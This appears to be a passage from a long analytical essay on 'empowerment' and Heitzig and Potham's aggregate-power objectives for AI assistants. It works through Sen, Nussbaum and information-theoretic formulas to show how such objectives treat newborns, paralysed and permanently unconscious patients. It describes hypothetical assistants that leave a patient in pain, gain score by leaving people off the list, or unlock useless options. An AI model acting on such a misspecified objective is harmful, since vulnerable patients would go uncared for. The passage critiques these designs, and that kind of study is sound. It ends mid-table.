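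| Most choice for everyone (Pumo) | Yes, for her potential | Yes, but his pain counts only through the choices it costs | No |
| Sentience or interests | Yes | Yes | No, if he certainly feels nothing |
| Potential for reason | Yes | Yes | No |
| Genetic basis, species or human relationships | Yes | Yes | Usually yes |

Every view in the table grants the paralysed man moral status, so we can object on his behalf without settling the dispute between them. Even a Kantian with the strictest criteria for moral status can recognize that an assistant is making a mistake if it treats his agony and his comfort as equal.

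The newborn loses her protection only if morality rests entirely on actual rationality, with no trustees to act for her and no duties of any other kind. Hardly anyone believes that. Griffin, for example, would say that she has no human rights but that letting her suffer is a grave wrong.

Whether a permanently unconscious man matters morally is an open question. People who base moral status on feeling can agree with the assistant that nothing is now good or bad for him. Those who base it on being human will say he is still owed decent care, but they then have to explain what care does for a person who will never experience it, perhaps by appealing to his dignity or to how he wanted to be treated. An assistant that doesn't turn him in bed is therefore easier to defend than one that leaves a conscious patient in pain, but only if the diagnosis is right.

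### The capability approach

The capability approach, which Amartya Sen began and Martha Nussbaum developed, also judges how well off people are by what they are able to do. Heitzig and Potham's individual power is a formal measure derived partly from this approach. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) objected that economists looked instead at what people own or how satisfied they feel. Two people may have identical bicycles, but if one is disabled and cannot ride, they are not equally able to get about. Asking how happy they are may hide this difference, since the disabled person may have learned to take pleasure in small mercies.

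Sen proposed looking at functionings, which are things a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life. A person's capability is her freedom to choose between different combinations of these. Sen thought the options she doesn't take can matter too. In standard consumer theory, a person is just as well off if she loses every option except the one she would have chosen, and Sen thought this missed the value of choosing. Empowerment objectives also count options a person has but doesn't take.

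London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turned the approach into a formal model for judging AI systems. They write a person's combination of functionings as

b = f(x; s, c),

where x is the resources she has, s is the society she lives in, c is her own characteristics, such as strong legs or good eyesight, and f is the way she uses the resources. Her freedom, Q, is the set of all the combinations she could reach by choosing different resources and different ways of using them.

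A set of reachable combinations resembles the set of outcomes in the empowerment formula, but each combination b lists functionings that people have reason to value, so replacing "well fed" with "starving" makes it worse. If a man can choose nothing, only one combination is left, the one his carers give him. His empowerment is still zero, the logarithm of 1, but that combination may include being fed, clean and free of pain, or none of these. London and Heidari also reject the idea that everything in a life fits on one scale. In their view, people have a right to be able to function above a basic minimum in each of several areas, so many options in one area don't make up for misery in another.

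This requires someone to decide which functionings matter and how much, as Sen admitted. The inventors of empowerment wanted to avoid such judgements.

Sen himself sometimes looked at what people had achieved instead of what they could choose. In 1984 South Africa produced about $2,340 per head and Sri Lanka about $360, but life expectancy was only 54 in South Africa and 70 in Sri Lanka. Sen noted that life expectancy measures an achievement, but he used it as a sign of freedom because nearly everyone who can live longer chooses to. You could say the same about freedom from severe pain. If almost anybody would choose it, then a person who gets it without choosing probably has something worth having.

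Sen's 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, treat well-being and agency as two separate ways of looking at a person, neither of which can be reduced to the other. On this view, a measure of agency alone, however good, would leave out a person's well-being, which also matters.

### Nussbaum's guardians

Nussbaum dealt more directly with people who cannot choose. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she argues that for most adults a government should aim at capability and leave the rest to them, so a person with plenty of food should be free to fast. For children, and for adults whose cognitive disabilities prevent them from choosing in some part of life, she thinks the right aim may be the functioning itself. That would mean making sure such a person gets food, healthcare and affection, not just that she could have them if she chose.

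Nussbaum's argument for functioning largely repairs a measure based on ability, because it gives an infant or a patient with severe brain damage a claim to be well. But she said that a life in a permanent vegetative state is not a human life in any meaningful way, since it has no possibility of thought, perception or attachment. Her argument therefore gives a permanently unconscious person little claim to be well.

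Nussbaum also wanted guardians to exercise political rights for people who cannot exercise them. In a 2009 article, she argued that equal respect requires an equal right to vote and serve on juries. If a person's disability is so severe that they cannot form a view about the candidates, their guardian should vote on their behalf and in their interests, because otherwise, she wrote, people with such disabilities would not count.

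One of Wasserman and McMahan's two objections is that this argument proves too much. Nobody appoints guardians to vote for 12-year-olds, who understand far more about an election than the people for whom guardians would vote, and nobody thinks this insults the children's dignity. They conclude that the right to vote cannot be part of having full moral status. They add that elections can also affect the interests of wolves, for example when a candidate supports shooting them from helicopters.

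Their other complaint, which matters more here, is that a guardian can vote in a woman's interests, but the vote is still the guardian's. Moving someone's arm in a way she enjoys does not help her to move it, unless she directs the movement or at least agrees to it. Likewise, voting is a decision, and she has not made one. The right to vote also includes the right to vote foolishly, which a responsible guardian could never exercise for her. Nussbaum herself concedes that on a jury the guardian would use her own judgement, and that there would be no point in bringing the disabled person into the jury room. For Nussbaum, what matters is that the person's name is in the pool.

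Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers have tried to narrow the gap by describing a good trustee as a mental prosthesis that works out a person's idea of a good life from her reactions. Wasserman and McMahan compare such a trustee to a tailor, since a customer who says where a suit is too tight hasn't made the suit, even if it fits him perfectly.

This criticism seems right. Wasserman and McMahan still agree that people with the most severe limitations have some claim to help to survive, be comfortable and lead richer lives. They deny only that this help makes the guardian's actions the person's own. If that is so, a guardian can protect someone's interests without increasing her agency, and a measure of agency won't capture what the guardian achieves.

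### Sen on control and effective power

Wasserman and McMahan make an exception for someone who could once decide for herself. If she left instructions, a surrogate who follows them is carrying out her will. Sen used a case like this in 1983 to argue that people can be free without being in control.

Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, sets out the argument. You might control which of two outcomes happens by making a choice that settles the matter. Or you might make no choice, but what happens is what you would have chosen. Sen's example of the second case is an unconscious patient who would have refused a certain treatment. The doctors withhold it because that is what the patient would want, even though they believe this will lower the chances of recovery. Sen thought this served the patient's liberty, and that seeing liberty only in terms of who exercises control was "inadequate".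 He later used the term "effective power" for having outcomes follow one's will, regardless of who controls them.

The patient's actions carry no information about the treatment, so empowerment is zero. Suppose we measure the channel from his preferences instead. If he would have got treatment A had he preferred A, and B had he preferred B, that channel has a capacity of

log2 2 = 1 bit.

Replacing actions with preferences gives the unconscious man some influence over his own care. It would do the same for a paralysed man who made his wishes known before he lost the ability to speak.

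Sen judges effective power by comparing what happens with what the person would have chosen. The capacity formula doesn't include this comparison, so a doctor who reliably did the opposite of what his patients wanted would also give each of them a capacity of 1 bit, even though they would not have effective power in Sen's sense.

Pettit adds conditions that rule out other cases that only look like freedom. It isn't enough for a patient to get what he wants by luck. He has to get it because he wants it, and the result would have to change if he wanted something else. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Pettit also adds a condition of his own, which he thinks Sen's argument supports: whether the patient gets what he wants should not depend on the goodwill of whoever is in charge. If the doctors follow his wishes only while they are in a kind mood, he is at their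 mercy, even if they stay in that mood.

A person can meet these conditions without constantly giving orders. Pettit describes arrangements that run by themselves for as long as they suit a person, and that she would change if they stopped suiting her. His later chapter *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* distinguishes this virtual control from active control. Virtual control is a good description of a well-run household, where a disabled woman may rarely have to tell her carers anything. But it depends on her being able to complain, or on someone noticing that she would if she could.

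Pettit was defending Sen against G. A. Cohen, who had accused Sen of "athleticism", the idea that a life goes well only if the person actively brings about most of what is good in it. Pettit thinks the charge is unfair because Sen holds that other people's efforts can also serve a person's freedom. The charge fits empowerment better, since empowerment counts other people's help only if the person's own actions affect that help.

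Sen's distinction applies to anyone whose preferences others can discover. The dying patient who asks for sedation has effective power if the staff carry out her request, even while she is asleep and controls nothing. The sedated man may have told his wife what he would want. A newborn has never had a view about her medical treatment that doctors could follow, so they have to ask what would be good for her.

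## Longer horizons, caregivers and heavier weights for the weakest

Deciding what would be good for a newborn requires the kind of judgement that the inventors of empowerment hoped to avoid. A designer who shares that hope could still measure the channel from a person's actions to their outcomes and change only how the assistant counts it. The assistant could look further ahead, credit a moral patient with her caregivers' actions, judge people against their own best score, or give the most weight to whoever has the least empowerment.

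### Looking further ahead

A baby who can only cry scores 0.62 bits over ten minutes. Over twenty years the same formula gives her a far higher score, because it covers every action in that period, and she will take most of them after she has learned to walk, talk and use a telephone. A patient in the middle of an operation scores zero over the next hour but above zero over the next day, because she will be awake for part of it.

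A long window can give different situations the same score. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) calculated the empowerment of every cell in a small grid for windows of 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps. In 32 steps the agent could get from almost any cell to almost any other, so nearly all the cells had the same score. Similarly, if the baby will grow up able to do much the same things whether or not anyone comforts her tonight, a twenty-year window would score both nights alike.

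Schneider and colleagues respond by combining many windows into what they call discounted empowerment:

E_λ = Σ_k λ^k E_(k+1), with k running from 0 to H.

E_(k+1) is the empowerment over a window of k + 1 steps, H sets the longest window, and λ is a number up to 1. The smaller λ is, the less longer windows count. Suppose a patient will be unconscious for five more hours and will score 4 bits in any window that ends after she wakes. Over windows of one to ten hours, her weighted total with λ = 0.9 is 9.7 bits, or 37 per cent of the total for someone who scores 4 bits in every window. With λ = 0.5 it is 0.24 bits, or 3 per cent.

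The same dependence appears when an assistant adds up scores over time and discounts the later ones. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) used a discount factor of 0.99 per step in a small simulated game. If a step is a year, what a newborn can do at twenty still counts for 82 per cent of its full value. If a step is an hour, what she can do a week from now counts for 18 per cent, and what she can do on her first birthday counts for less than one part in 10^38.

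Information theory doesn't determine how long the horizon should be. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) criticises empowerment for needing an arbitrary horizon, and gives an example in which the score depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) points out that averaging a score over the long run is a separate choice, not part of the definition of channel capacity. The designer therefore has to decide how much a baby's adulthood should count towards her care today.

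A longer horizon does not help a person who will never be able to act. Under the limit that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give, someone whose only possible action is to do nothing can score at most T log2 1 over T steps, which is zero for any T.

A longer window can lower a dying patient's score. A patient with two days left may score 2 bits over the next hour, but she scores zero over the next week on the 2005 definition. If the channel's output is the state of the world instead, she keeps some influence, for example through a letter she dictates.

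Even where the longer horizon works, it leads the assistant to value the baby for the adult she will become. Suppose two newborns have the same painful condition, but one will recover and the other will die within three weeks. An assistant with a long horizon has good reason to keep the first baby healthy, and to treat her pain if it might harm her development. It has almost no reason to treat the second baby's pain, although a nurse would try to relieve both.

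### Crediting a person with what caregivers do

A baby's father can do a great deal for her, so perhaps his actions should count as hers. The assistant would then measure the channel from both people's actions to the state of the room. The information splits into two parts:

I(A_b, A_f; S) = I(A_f; S) + I(A_b; S | A_f),

where A_b is what the baby does and A_f is what her father does. If he can bring about 64 states of the room, and the observer does not record crying separately, the total can reach 6 bits. All 6 come from the first part. Once the observer knows what the father did, the baby's crying provides no further information about the light or the door.

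The sedated man would likewise score 6 bits without doing anything, because his score depends on what his nurse could do. An assistant could raise it by buying her a second telephone, and it would be just as high if she spent the shift ignoring him. If the assistant also counts the nurse's own score, the total includes her 6 bits twice.

*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018), which uses empowerment to control computer game characters, distinguishes a character's own empowerment from its transfer empowerment (its influence on what another character senses). This influence belongs to the character that acts, whether that character helps the other or, as in the paper, hinders it.

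The obvious improvement is to credit the baby only with actions that she influences. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (2022), a paper on training agents to coordinate, offers a suitable test. It measures transfer empowerment to the other agent's next action instead of to its sensors. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) explains that the sensor version also includes direct effects on the other agent's surroundings, while the action version isolates the influence on its decisions.

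The difference matters for a baby whose father hears every cry but never gets up. Her crying carries 1 bit to his hearing but none to his actions, so only the version that measures his actions shows that he is ignoring her.

Steering cannot give the baby more bits than her own signals carry. If she affects the room only through her father, no more information can get from her to the room than gets from her to him. Crying or staying quiet carries at most 1 bit, however many ways he can respond. If he answers four cries in five, she has 0.62 bits, which the original formula already gave her because her channel always ran through him. The repair therefore adds either the father's bits or bits she already had.

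The assistant could still help the father learn to tell a hungry cry from a cry of pain. If he responded differently to each, the baby would have three signals, including silence, and could score up to log2 3, or 1.58 bits. But this calculation treats the father's habits as fixed, and parents and babies adapt to each other. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* warns that the single-agent definition of empowerment does not extend directly to interacting agents.

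Heitzig and Potham also mention the possibility of measuring the power of groups to attain collective goals and basing the total on every group's score. Even a ward of 20 people would have 1,048,575 groups to score. The baby and her father would have a joint score, but almost all of it would come from him. The baby would also still have her own score as a group of one, and comforting her would not raise it.

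The sedated man steers nobody while he is asleep, even if his nurse is following instructions he gave last week.

### Dividing by a person's own maximum

Another idea is to judge people by how close they come to the most they could ever do:

R = E / M,

where E is a person's present score and M is the highest score that any available help could give her. A man who can operate one switch, and could never operate more, would score 1 out of 1. A woman who can reach 64 states but could reach 4,096 with the right help would score 6 out of 12. The ratio doesn't penalise him for an injury that nobody can repair, and it directs the assistant to the person with more room for improvement.

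For a permanently unconscious man, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. The designer could set it to 0, which counts him as completely disempowered, or to 1, which counts him as already having everything he can have. Adding a small number ε to the top and bottom gives ε/ε, which is again 1. Dividing by the typical human maximum instead, say 6 bits, gives 0/6, which is 0. In each case, nothing the assistant does for him can change his score.

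The ratio also behaves strangely as M approaches zero, where it breaks down. R rises by 1/M per extra bit, which is 1/6 for someone whose maximum is 6 bits and 100 for someone whose maximum is 0.01. The assistant therefore has more reason to secure a person's remaining influence as their maximum shrinks, until the maximum reaches zero and that reason disappears. Whether a patient's maximum is treated as zero may depend on whether a brain scan has found a signal.

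Defining other people's maximum, M, is also a problem. If M depends on the equipment that exists, inventing a better speech implant raises M for every paralysed person who doesn't yet have one, which lowers their ratios. An assistant that maximized the ratios would have a reason not to invent it.

### Aggregate power

When Yang and colleagues added a user's score to a bystander's, they gave the two equal weight, and they remarked that there is "no ground truth" about whom to prioritise. Heitzig and Potham propose an answer. They take each person's individual power I, their measure of how many goals someone could attain and how reliably, and combine these scores into aggregate power:

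P = −log2 Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h).

The sum runs over every person h, and ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula favours the weakest. In the simplest case, ξ is 1 and each person can choose among N goals with certainty. Individual power is then log2 N, and each person adds 1/N to the sum. Someone with 64 options adds 1/64, someone with two adds 1/2, and someone with one adds 1. The assistant tries to make the sum small, and the people with the fewest options add the most to it.

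Heitzig and Potham don't simply pick this formula because it looks fair. They list conditions that a measure of aggregate power should meet and prove that only this formula meets them, apart from the choice of ξ and of units. In plain words, the conditions are:

- P depends only on people's individual power.
- It doesn't matter which person has which amount.
- P changes smoothly, and it rises whenever anyone gains power.
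- A person whose power is the same under two options has no effect on which option ranks higher.
- Adding an all-powerful person to the population leaves P unchanged.
- If everyone's chances of attaining goals shrink by the same factor, the ranking of options stays the same.
- Moving some power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, as long as the stronger one doesn't end up behind.
- Some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up.
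- When there is only one person, her power over two unrelated parts of her life adds up.

The proof needs only one of the two conditions about losses and transfers. Under the first four conditions, you have to transform each person's bits by some function f, add up the results, and then transform the total. Because individual power is a logarithm, shrinking everyone's chances by the same factor subtracts the same number of bits from each person. Only three kinds of f keep the ranking unchanged when that happens: a straight line, a rising exponential, and the negative of a falling exponential. The transfer condition requires f to flatten out as people gain power, which leaves −2^(−ξI). The limit on trade-offs leads to the same function, because it caps what one person's gains can contribute. The last condition then makes the outer transformation a logarithm.

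Most of these conditions are reasonable if power is what you want to distribute. The first is the important one for moral patients. If P depends only on individual power, a person's pain can affect P only by changing someone's power, whatever the rest of the formula is.

### How much each person's bits count

Suppose one person gains a small amount of power. Differentiating P gives the rate at which it rises:

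∂P/∂I_h = ξ 2^(−ξ I_h) / Σ_j 2^(−ξ I_j).

This is the person's marginal weight. The denominator is the same for everyone, so weights differ only through the numerator, which shrinks toward zero as a person's power grows. The table shows how the weight divides among three people with 6, 1 and 0 bits.

| ξ | Share of the weight at 6 bits | Share at 1 bit | Share at 0 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 39% | 55% |
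| 1 | 1% | 33% | 66% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 20% | 80% |

Now take only two people, a woman with 6 bits and a paralysed man with 0, and set ξ to 1. At the start,

P = −log2(1/64 + 1) = −0.02.

Giving the man a reliable switch raises his empowerment to 1 bit and increases P by about 0.98, to 0.96. Raising the woman's from 6 bits to 12 gives her 4,096 options instead of 64 but increases P by only about 0.02. A plain sum would have ranked her gain of 6 bits above his gain of 1.

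This strongly favours patients who might be reachable. Suppose the man is unresponsive and an interface has a one-in-five chance of giving him 1 bit. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula for uncertainty, in its simplest setting, trying the interface is worth 0.15 bits of aggregate power, nearly seven times as much as doubling the woman's score. Under a plain sum, the attempt would be worth 0.2 bits and doubling her score would be worth 6.

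Trade-offs are milder among people who have plenty of options. In a footnote to their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham calculate that the assistant can make up for removing one option from someone who has 20 by giving two more to another person with 20, or five more to a person with 40.

Heitzig and Potham also expect an assistant that follows their measure to divide resources equally between two people, unless larger shares become disproportionately more useful. Their example assumes both people turn resources into power in the same way. If one of them is permanently unconscious and gets no power from any amount of a resource, such as a nurse's time, the sum is smallest when the other person gets all of it.

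### Protecting a person's last choice

A person with 1 bit has one choice between two goals. Heitzig and Potham show in Corollary 4.1 that gains to k other people who also had 1 bit can never justify taking that choice away if k is no greater than 2^ξ − 1. Reducing the one person to 0 bits then always lowers P, however powerful the others become.

You can check this by comparing the sums. Before the change, the k + 1 people contribute

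(k + 1) × 2^(−ξ),

which is at most 1 when k is no greater than 2^ξ − 1. Afterwards, the person who lost her choice contributes 1 on her own, and the others still contribute something, however powerful they are. The sum has therefore grown, and P has fallen.

With ξ = 1, the guarantee holds against one other person but not against two. Three people with 1 bit each contribute a total of 1.5. If one drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3, the total falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, so P goes up and the assistant approves. Guaranteeing one person's last choice against a million others would take a ξ of about 20.

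Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it on the grounds that everyone has certain minimal rights. This defence is reasonable for a paralysed man whose only choice is whether to call for help. But guaranteeing such rights also counts against sedating a dying woman who would gladly give up her last choice for sleep, and it does nothing for a person with 0 bits, who has no choice left to protect.

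### Adding up a lifetime before comparing people

The order of the steps also affects who counts as weak. Aggregate power compares people at one moment, so a newborn is near the bottom along with the permanently unconscious man. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that works out each person's lifetime power first and compares people afterwards. With its extra parameters set to 1 and no uncertainty about the future, lifetime power is

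L_h = −log2 Σ_t γ^t 2^(−I_h(t)),

where t counts the years from now and γ is the discount factor. Take γ = 0.97 and an indefinitely long future. A healthy adult who keeps 6 bits scores 0.94. A newborn with 0 bits for two years and 6 from then on scores −1.30, and someone who stays at 0 scores −5.06. This ordering recognises that the newborn's weakness is temporary, which is what the longer horizon tried to achieve.

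Heitzig and Potham suggest that γ could depend on a person's life expectancy. For a woman in the last year of her life, γ would be close to zero, leaving only the present year in the sum. If she has 1 bit, she scores 1.00, slightly more than the healthy adult with 6 bits and decades ahead of her, so the assistant would give the dying woman slightly less weight. This odd result arises because every additional year, even a good one, adds a positive amount to the sum and so lowers the score.

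### A person who stays at zero

Return to aggregate power at one moment, and replace the paralysed man with one who is permanently unconscious. Whatever anyone does, the same things follow from his actions, and his power stays at 0. With ξ = 1 he contributes 2^0 = 1 to the sum, so

P = −log2(1 + R),

where R is what everybody else contributes. His comfort appears nowhere in this expression. P has the same value whether someone turns him in bed or leaves him to develop sores, unless the difference affects somebody else's power. The result is the same for a patient who cannot act but can still feel pain. He has the largest marginal weight of anyone, but the weight multiplies a change in his power, and that change is always zero.

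Turning him does reduce other people's options. If a nurse's options fall from 64 to 60 for the hour, P falls from −0.0224 to −0.0238. The loss is tiny, but turning him produces no gain in P to offset it.

Heitzig and Potham's assistant would not always refuse, because they don't want it to pursue the highest score no matter what. It chooses at random, with odds of 2^(βd) to 1 in favour of the higher-scoring option, where d is the difference between the options in bits and β sets how strict the choice is. In their 2025 experiments β went up to 5. At that value, an assistant that looks only one hour ahead turns the man 49.9 per cent of the time, whether or not being turned is agony for him.

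Including him in the sum also affects what the assistant does for others. Suppose it can raise the healthy woman from 6 bits to 12 without making anyone worse off. With him in the sum, this improves P by only 0.022 bits, so the assistant helps her 52 per cent of the time. If she were the only person counted, the improvement would be 6 bits, and the odds would be about a billion to one in favour of helping her. A stricter assistant, with a much larger β, would help her more reliably, but it would also more reliably fail to turn him.

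### Who is on the list

The designer could also leave the unconscious man out of the sum. The table compares the effect of this on aggregate power with the effects of several ways of helping the people in the sum.

| People counted | Sum | P (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Woman at 6 bits, man at 0 | 1.0156 | −0.02 |
| Woman at 12 bits, man at 0 | 1.0002 | −0.0004 |
| Woman at 6 bits, man at 1 | 0.5156 | 0.96 |
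| Woman at 6 bits, man at 6 | 0.0313 | 5 |
| Woman at 6 bits, man not counted | 0.0156 | 6 |

Leaving him out raises P by about 6 bits, more than the assistant could achieve by curing him completely and making him as powerful as the woman. Leaving out anyone with finite power raises P, because each person adds a positive amount to the sum. The weights meant to protect the weakest make this gain largest when they are the ones left out. With a plain total, leaving out someone who scores zero changes nothing.

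Heitzig and Potham can reply that their assistant doesn't choose who is on the list. Their model fixes the set of people, and the assistant only compares futures for those people, so it cannot raise P by leaving someone out. This is a good reply as long as the list is fixed. In practice, somebody has to write the list or build software to recognise people, and update it when a patient arrives on the ward. If engineers compared two versions of that software by the value of P, the version that failed to recognise unconscious patients would score much higher.

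Heitzig and Potham expect disputes over the list, and questions about population ethics, on a very large scale. In 2025 they added that the same would be true of any other approach to aligning AI. Every approach does need some list, but the formula makes mistakes in the list unusually attractive, and these mistakes can arise on a single ward as easily as in a whole population.

Births and deaths change the list even when no one has made a mistake. If a newborn with 0 bits joins a woman with 6, P falls from 6 to −0.02, even if the baby is healthy and her mother is delighted. If the designer removes people from the list when they die, the death of a person with 0 bits raises P by the same amount. Keeping the dead on the list at 0 bits prevents this, but then the unconscious man's death does not change P.

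## Measuring goals attained, and giving the goals weights

Aggregate power can help only people whose individual power changes. When every option is certain to work, individual power closely resembles channel capacity. But Heitzig and Potham start from goals instead of actions. They ask how likely each possible goal is to come about if a person pursues it, and a goal can come about even for someone who does nothing.

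### How individual power works

A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the lamp is on. The assistant does not try to find out which goals a person actually has. It uses a list of possible goals and a model of how she would behave if she were pursuing each of them. For each goal g, it calculates C_g, the chance that the goal comes about, reduced for any delay. A goal that she has already attained has a C_g of 1, and one that can no longer come about has a C_g of 0. For the rest,

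C_g(now) = γ × average of C_g(next),

where the average covers everything that could happen next, given what she, the assistant and everyone else are likely to do. The discount factor γ is below 1. If γ is 0.9 and a goal is certain to come about in three steps, C_g is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73.

Individual power combines all the goals:

I = log2 Σ_g C_g^ζ, with ζ above 1.

Someone who can attain either of two goals with certainty has log2 (1 + 1), or 1 bit. The paralysed man's cheek switch turns the lamp on or off as he intends nine times in ten. With the exponent ζ set to 2, he has log2 (0.9² + 0.9²), or 0.70 bits. The exponent penalises unreliable options. Heitzig and Potham want a person who can choose between two certain outcomes to count as more powerful than one who can choose between two coin tosses, which requires ζ to be above 1. They suggest 2.

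The measure depends on how people actually behave, which corrects one of the errors of channel capacity. An unlocked phone in a baby's cot adds almost nothing to the baby's individual power, because a good model of babies would not predict that she will find the fire brigade's number. Heitzig and Potham also show that an assistant would avoid offering people too many options. In their simplest example, the best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β describes how consistently a person picks the option that serves her goal. With ζ = 2, the best number is about 19 for someone with a β of 3, but only two for someone with a β of 1. It is sensible to adjust the number of options like this for a person with a cognitive disability.

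C_g also takes other people's actions into account. If a nurse will give a man morphine whether or not he asks for it, the goal of being free from pain has a C_g of 1, even if he cannot ask. Unlike channel capacity, C_g counts this help, and it comes close to what Sen called effective power. It therefore seems to be the right quantity for people who cannot act.

### A man who cannot act

Suppose a man can neither move nor signal, and in an hour he will be either comfortable or in pain. Treat each outcome as one goal, assume that he has not attained either yet, and set ζ to 2 with no discounting. Heitzig and Potham do not discuss such a patient, so the example is not theirs, but the calculation uses their formula unchanged. He behaves the same way whichever goal he has, so each C_g is simply the chance that the outcome happens anyway:

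- If he is certain to be in pain, he has log2 (0² + 1²) = 0 bits.
- If comfort and pain are equally likely, he has log2 (0.5² + 0.5²) = −1 bit.
- If he is certain to be comfortable, he has log2 (1² + 0²) = 0 bits.

An assistant that replaced certain agony with an even chance of relief would lower his score. Even a drug that worked nine times in ten would leave him at −0.29 bits, below his score with no drug. His score rises with predictability, so relief avoids lowering it only if the relief is certain, and then he scores the same as he would in certain pain.

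In Heitzig and Potham's general results, a person who faces one certain outcome scores 0 bits, and with ζ = 2 a person who faces k equally likely outcomes scores −log2 k. They interpret the first case as one in which neither the person nor "nature" has any power, and the second as one in which nature has all of it. In their 2025 paper, they note that with ζ = 2 scores range symmetrically from −log2 k to log2 k. These scores describe reasonably well who controls what, but they are a poor guide to looking after someone.

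If the man is certain to be in pain, his score is already zero, the highest possible, so better care cannot raise it. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to at most 1, and squaring a probability never makes it larger, so the sum inside the logarithm cannot exceed 1 and its logarithm cannot exceed zero.

The example assumed that he had attained no goal at the start, but Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal. The present state therefore always counts as a goal attained, which keeps scores from falling below zero. Whether this changes the ranking depends on how the list of goals describes the present. They suggest making every possible state a separate goal, which adds 1 to each sum. Alternatively, "in pain" could be a single goal covering both the present and the next hour.

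| The next hour | No goal attained yet (bits) | Present state is a separate goal (bits) | "In pain" already attained (bits) | "Comfortable" already attained (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain comfort | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even chance | −1 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Certain pain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With separate states, the problem remains, but the penalty for uncertainty shrinks from 1 bit to 0.42 bits. The broader goals give the ranking a nurse would want when a man is in pain, but a man who is comfortable gains 1 bit from being hurt, because pain is the goal he has not yet attained.

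### Why comfort and pain score the same

The cause is an axiom that Heitzig and Potham call neutrality. It requires individual power to depend only on how many goals have each value of C_g, not on which goals they are. If comfort has a C_g of 1 and pain has 0, swapping the two values leaves the score unchanged, just as relabelling outcomes leaves channel capacity unchanged. This holds for any formula that satisfies the axiom. Changing ζ does not help, because with ζ = 1 all three of the man's prospects score 0, and with ζ below 1 uncertainty scores higher than both certain comfort and certain pain.

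Heitzig and Potham want neutrality so that the assistant doesn't have to guess what anyone wants. That works for a woman who can choose comfort for herself, but the man can't, and nothing else in the formula leads the assistant to choose it for him.

The measure is neutral only between goals on the list, which someone has to choose. Suppose the list contains "fed", "warm" and "clean" along with "hungry", "cold" and "dirty". A well-nursed man attains the first three goals and a neglected man attains the other three, so each scores log2 3, or 1.58 bits. If we replace the three bad goals with one that every state satisfies, such as "something happens", the neglected man attains one goal and scores 0, while the well-nursed man attains four and scores 2 bits.

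The shorter list formally satisfies the rule that every state belongs to a goal, and the formula still treats all the listed goals alike. But by leaving out "hungry", the designer has in effect given it a weight of zero, which hardly fits the idea of including whatever a person might conceivably want. Heitzig and Potham recognise that a badly chosen list can distort the measure, for instance if some goals appear in many more versions than others. Partly for this reason, they suggest using every possible state, which would bring "hungry" back.

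### From individual power to empowerment

In a paper dated November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues worked out how individual power relates to channel capacity. Between the two they place goal revelation, the mutual information between the goal a person is pursuing and everything that then happens. It measures how much an observer could learn about her goal by watching events. They prove that

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information generated by her actual actions ≤ empowerment.

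The floor comes from imagining an observer who guesses the goal from the outcome. If people usually attain whatever they pursue, the guess is usually right, and Fano's inequality, a standard result, converts that success rate into a minimum amount of information. The next step holds because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does. The last step holds for the same reason that effective empowerment cannot exceed capacity.

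For the man with the unreliable cheek switch, whose two goals are "lamp on" and "lamp off", all four quantities equal 0.53 bits when ζ is 1. His individual power is higher, at 0.85 bits, because the chain limits only the floor calculated from that power. The proof of the floor assumes that no two goals can come about in the same period, that the person starts with none of them attained, and that the observer initially considers them equally likely.

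A large value at one point in the chain does not guarantee a large value further down. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues first illustrate this with an assistant that can unlock only one of two things for a person with four possible goals: a board of seven switches unrelated to her goals, or the moves that would let her attain any of them. Over three steps, the board gives her 9 bits of empowerment and the moves give her 3.70, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment unlocks the board. She then attains none of her goals, and goal revelation is zero instead of 2 bits.

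Their second example is a device that, nine times in ten, delivers whichever of two goals a person pursues. If somebody rewires it to deliver the other goal each time, revelation stays at 0.9 bits, although the person never gets what she wants. The floor drops from 0.53 bits to zero because it depends on whether she attains the goal she pursues.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then compared the measures in 50,000 randomly generated situations, in which a simulated person had eight actions and five possible outcomes. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The situations came in sets of 50. The same situation had the most empowerment and the most revelation in 57.8 per cent of sets, and the most revelation and the highest floor in 41.8 per cent. Random picks would match in only 2 per cent, so the measures are clearly related, but an assistant would often choose differently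 depending on which it used.

These conditions favoured agreement, since every outcome was a possible goal and nothing had been rewired. The simulated people also always chose the action most likely to attain their goal, so the results are about people who can act well. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures is a safe objective by itself.

The man who cannot act has zero empowerment, and every quantity below empowerment in the chain is also zero. An observer therefore cannot learn what he wants by watching what happens, however long they watch. This matters when a designer tries to replace neutrality with something better.

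### Giving comfort more weight than pain

The simplest change is to give each goal a weight:

I_w = log2 Σ_g w_g C_g^ζ.

If comfort has a weight of 0.9 and pain a weight of 0.1, then with ζ = 2, certain comfort scores log2 0.9 = −0.15 bits, an even chance of each scores log2 0.25 = −2, and certain pain scores log2 0.1 = −3.32. The order is now right, but only because the weights differ enough. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, certain pain would score −1.74 and still rank above an even chance of comfort.

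Smaller chances of relief cause trouble even with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Chance of comfort | Score with ζ = 2 (bits) | Score with ζ = 1 (bits) |
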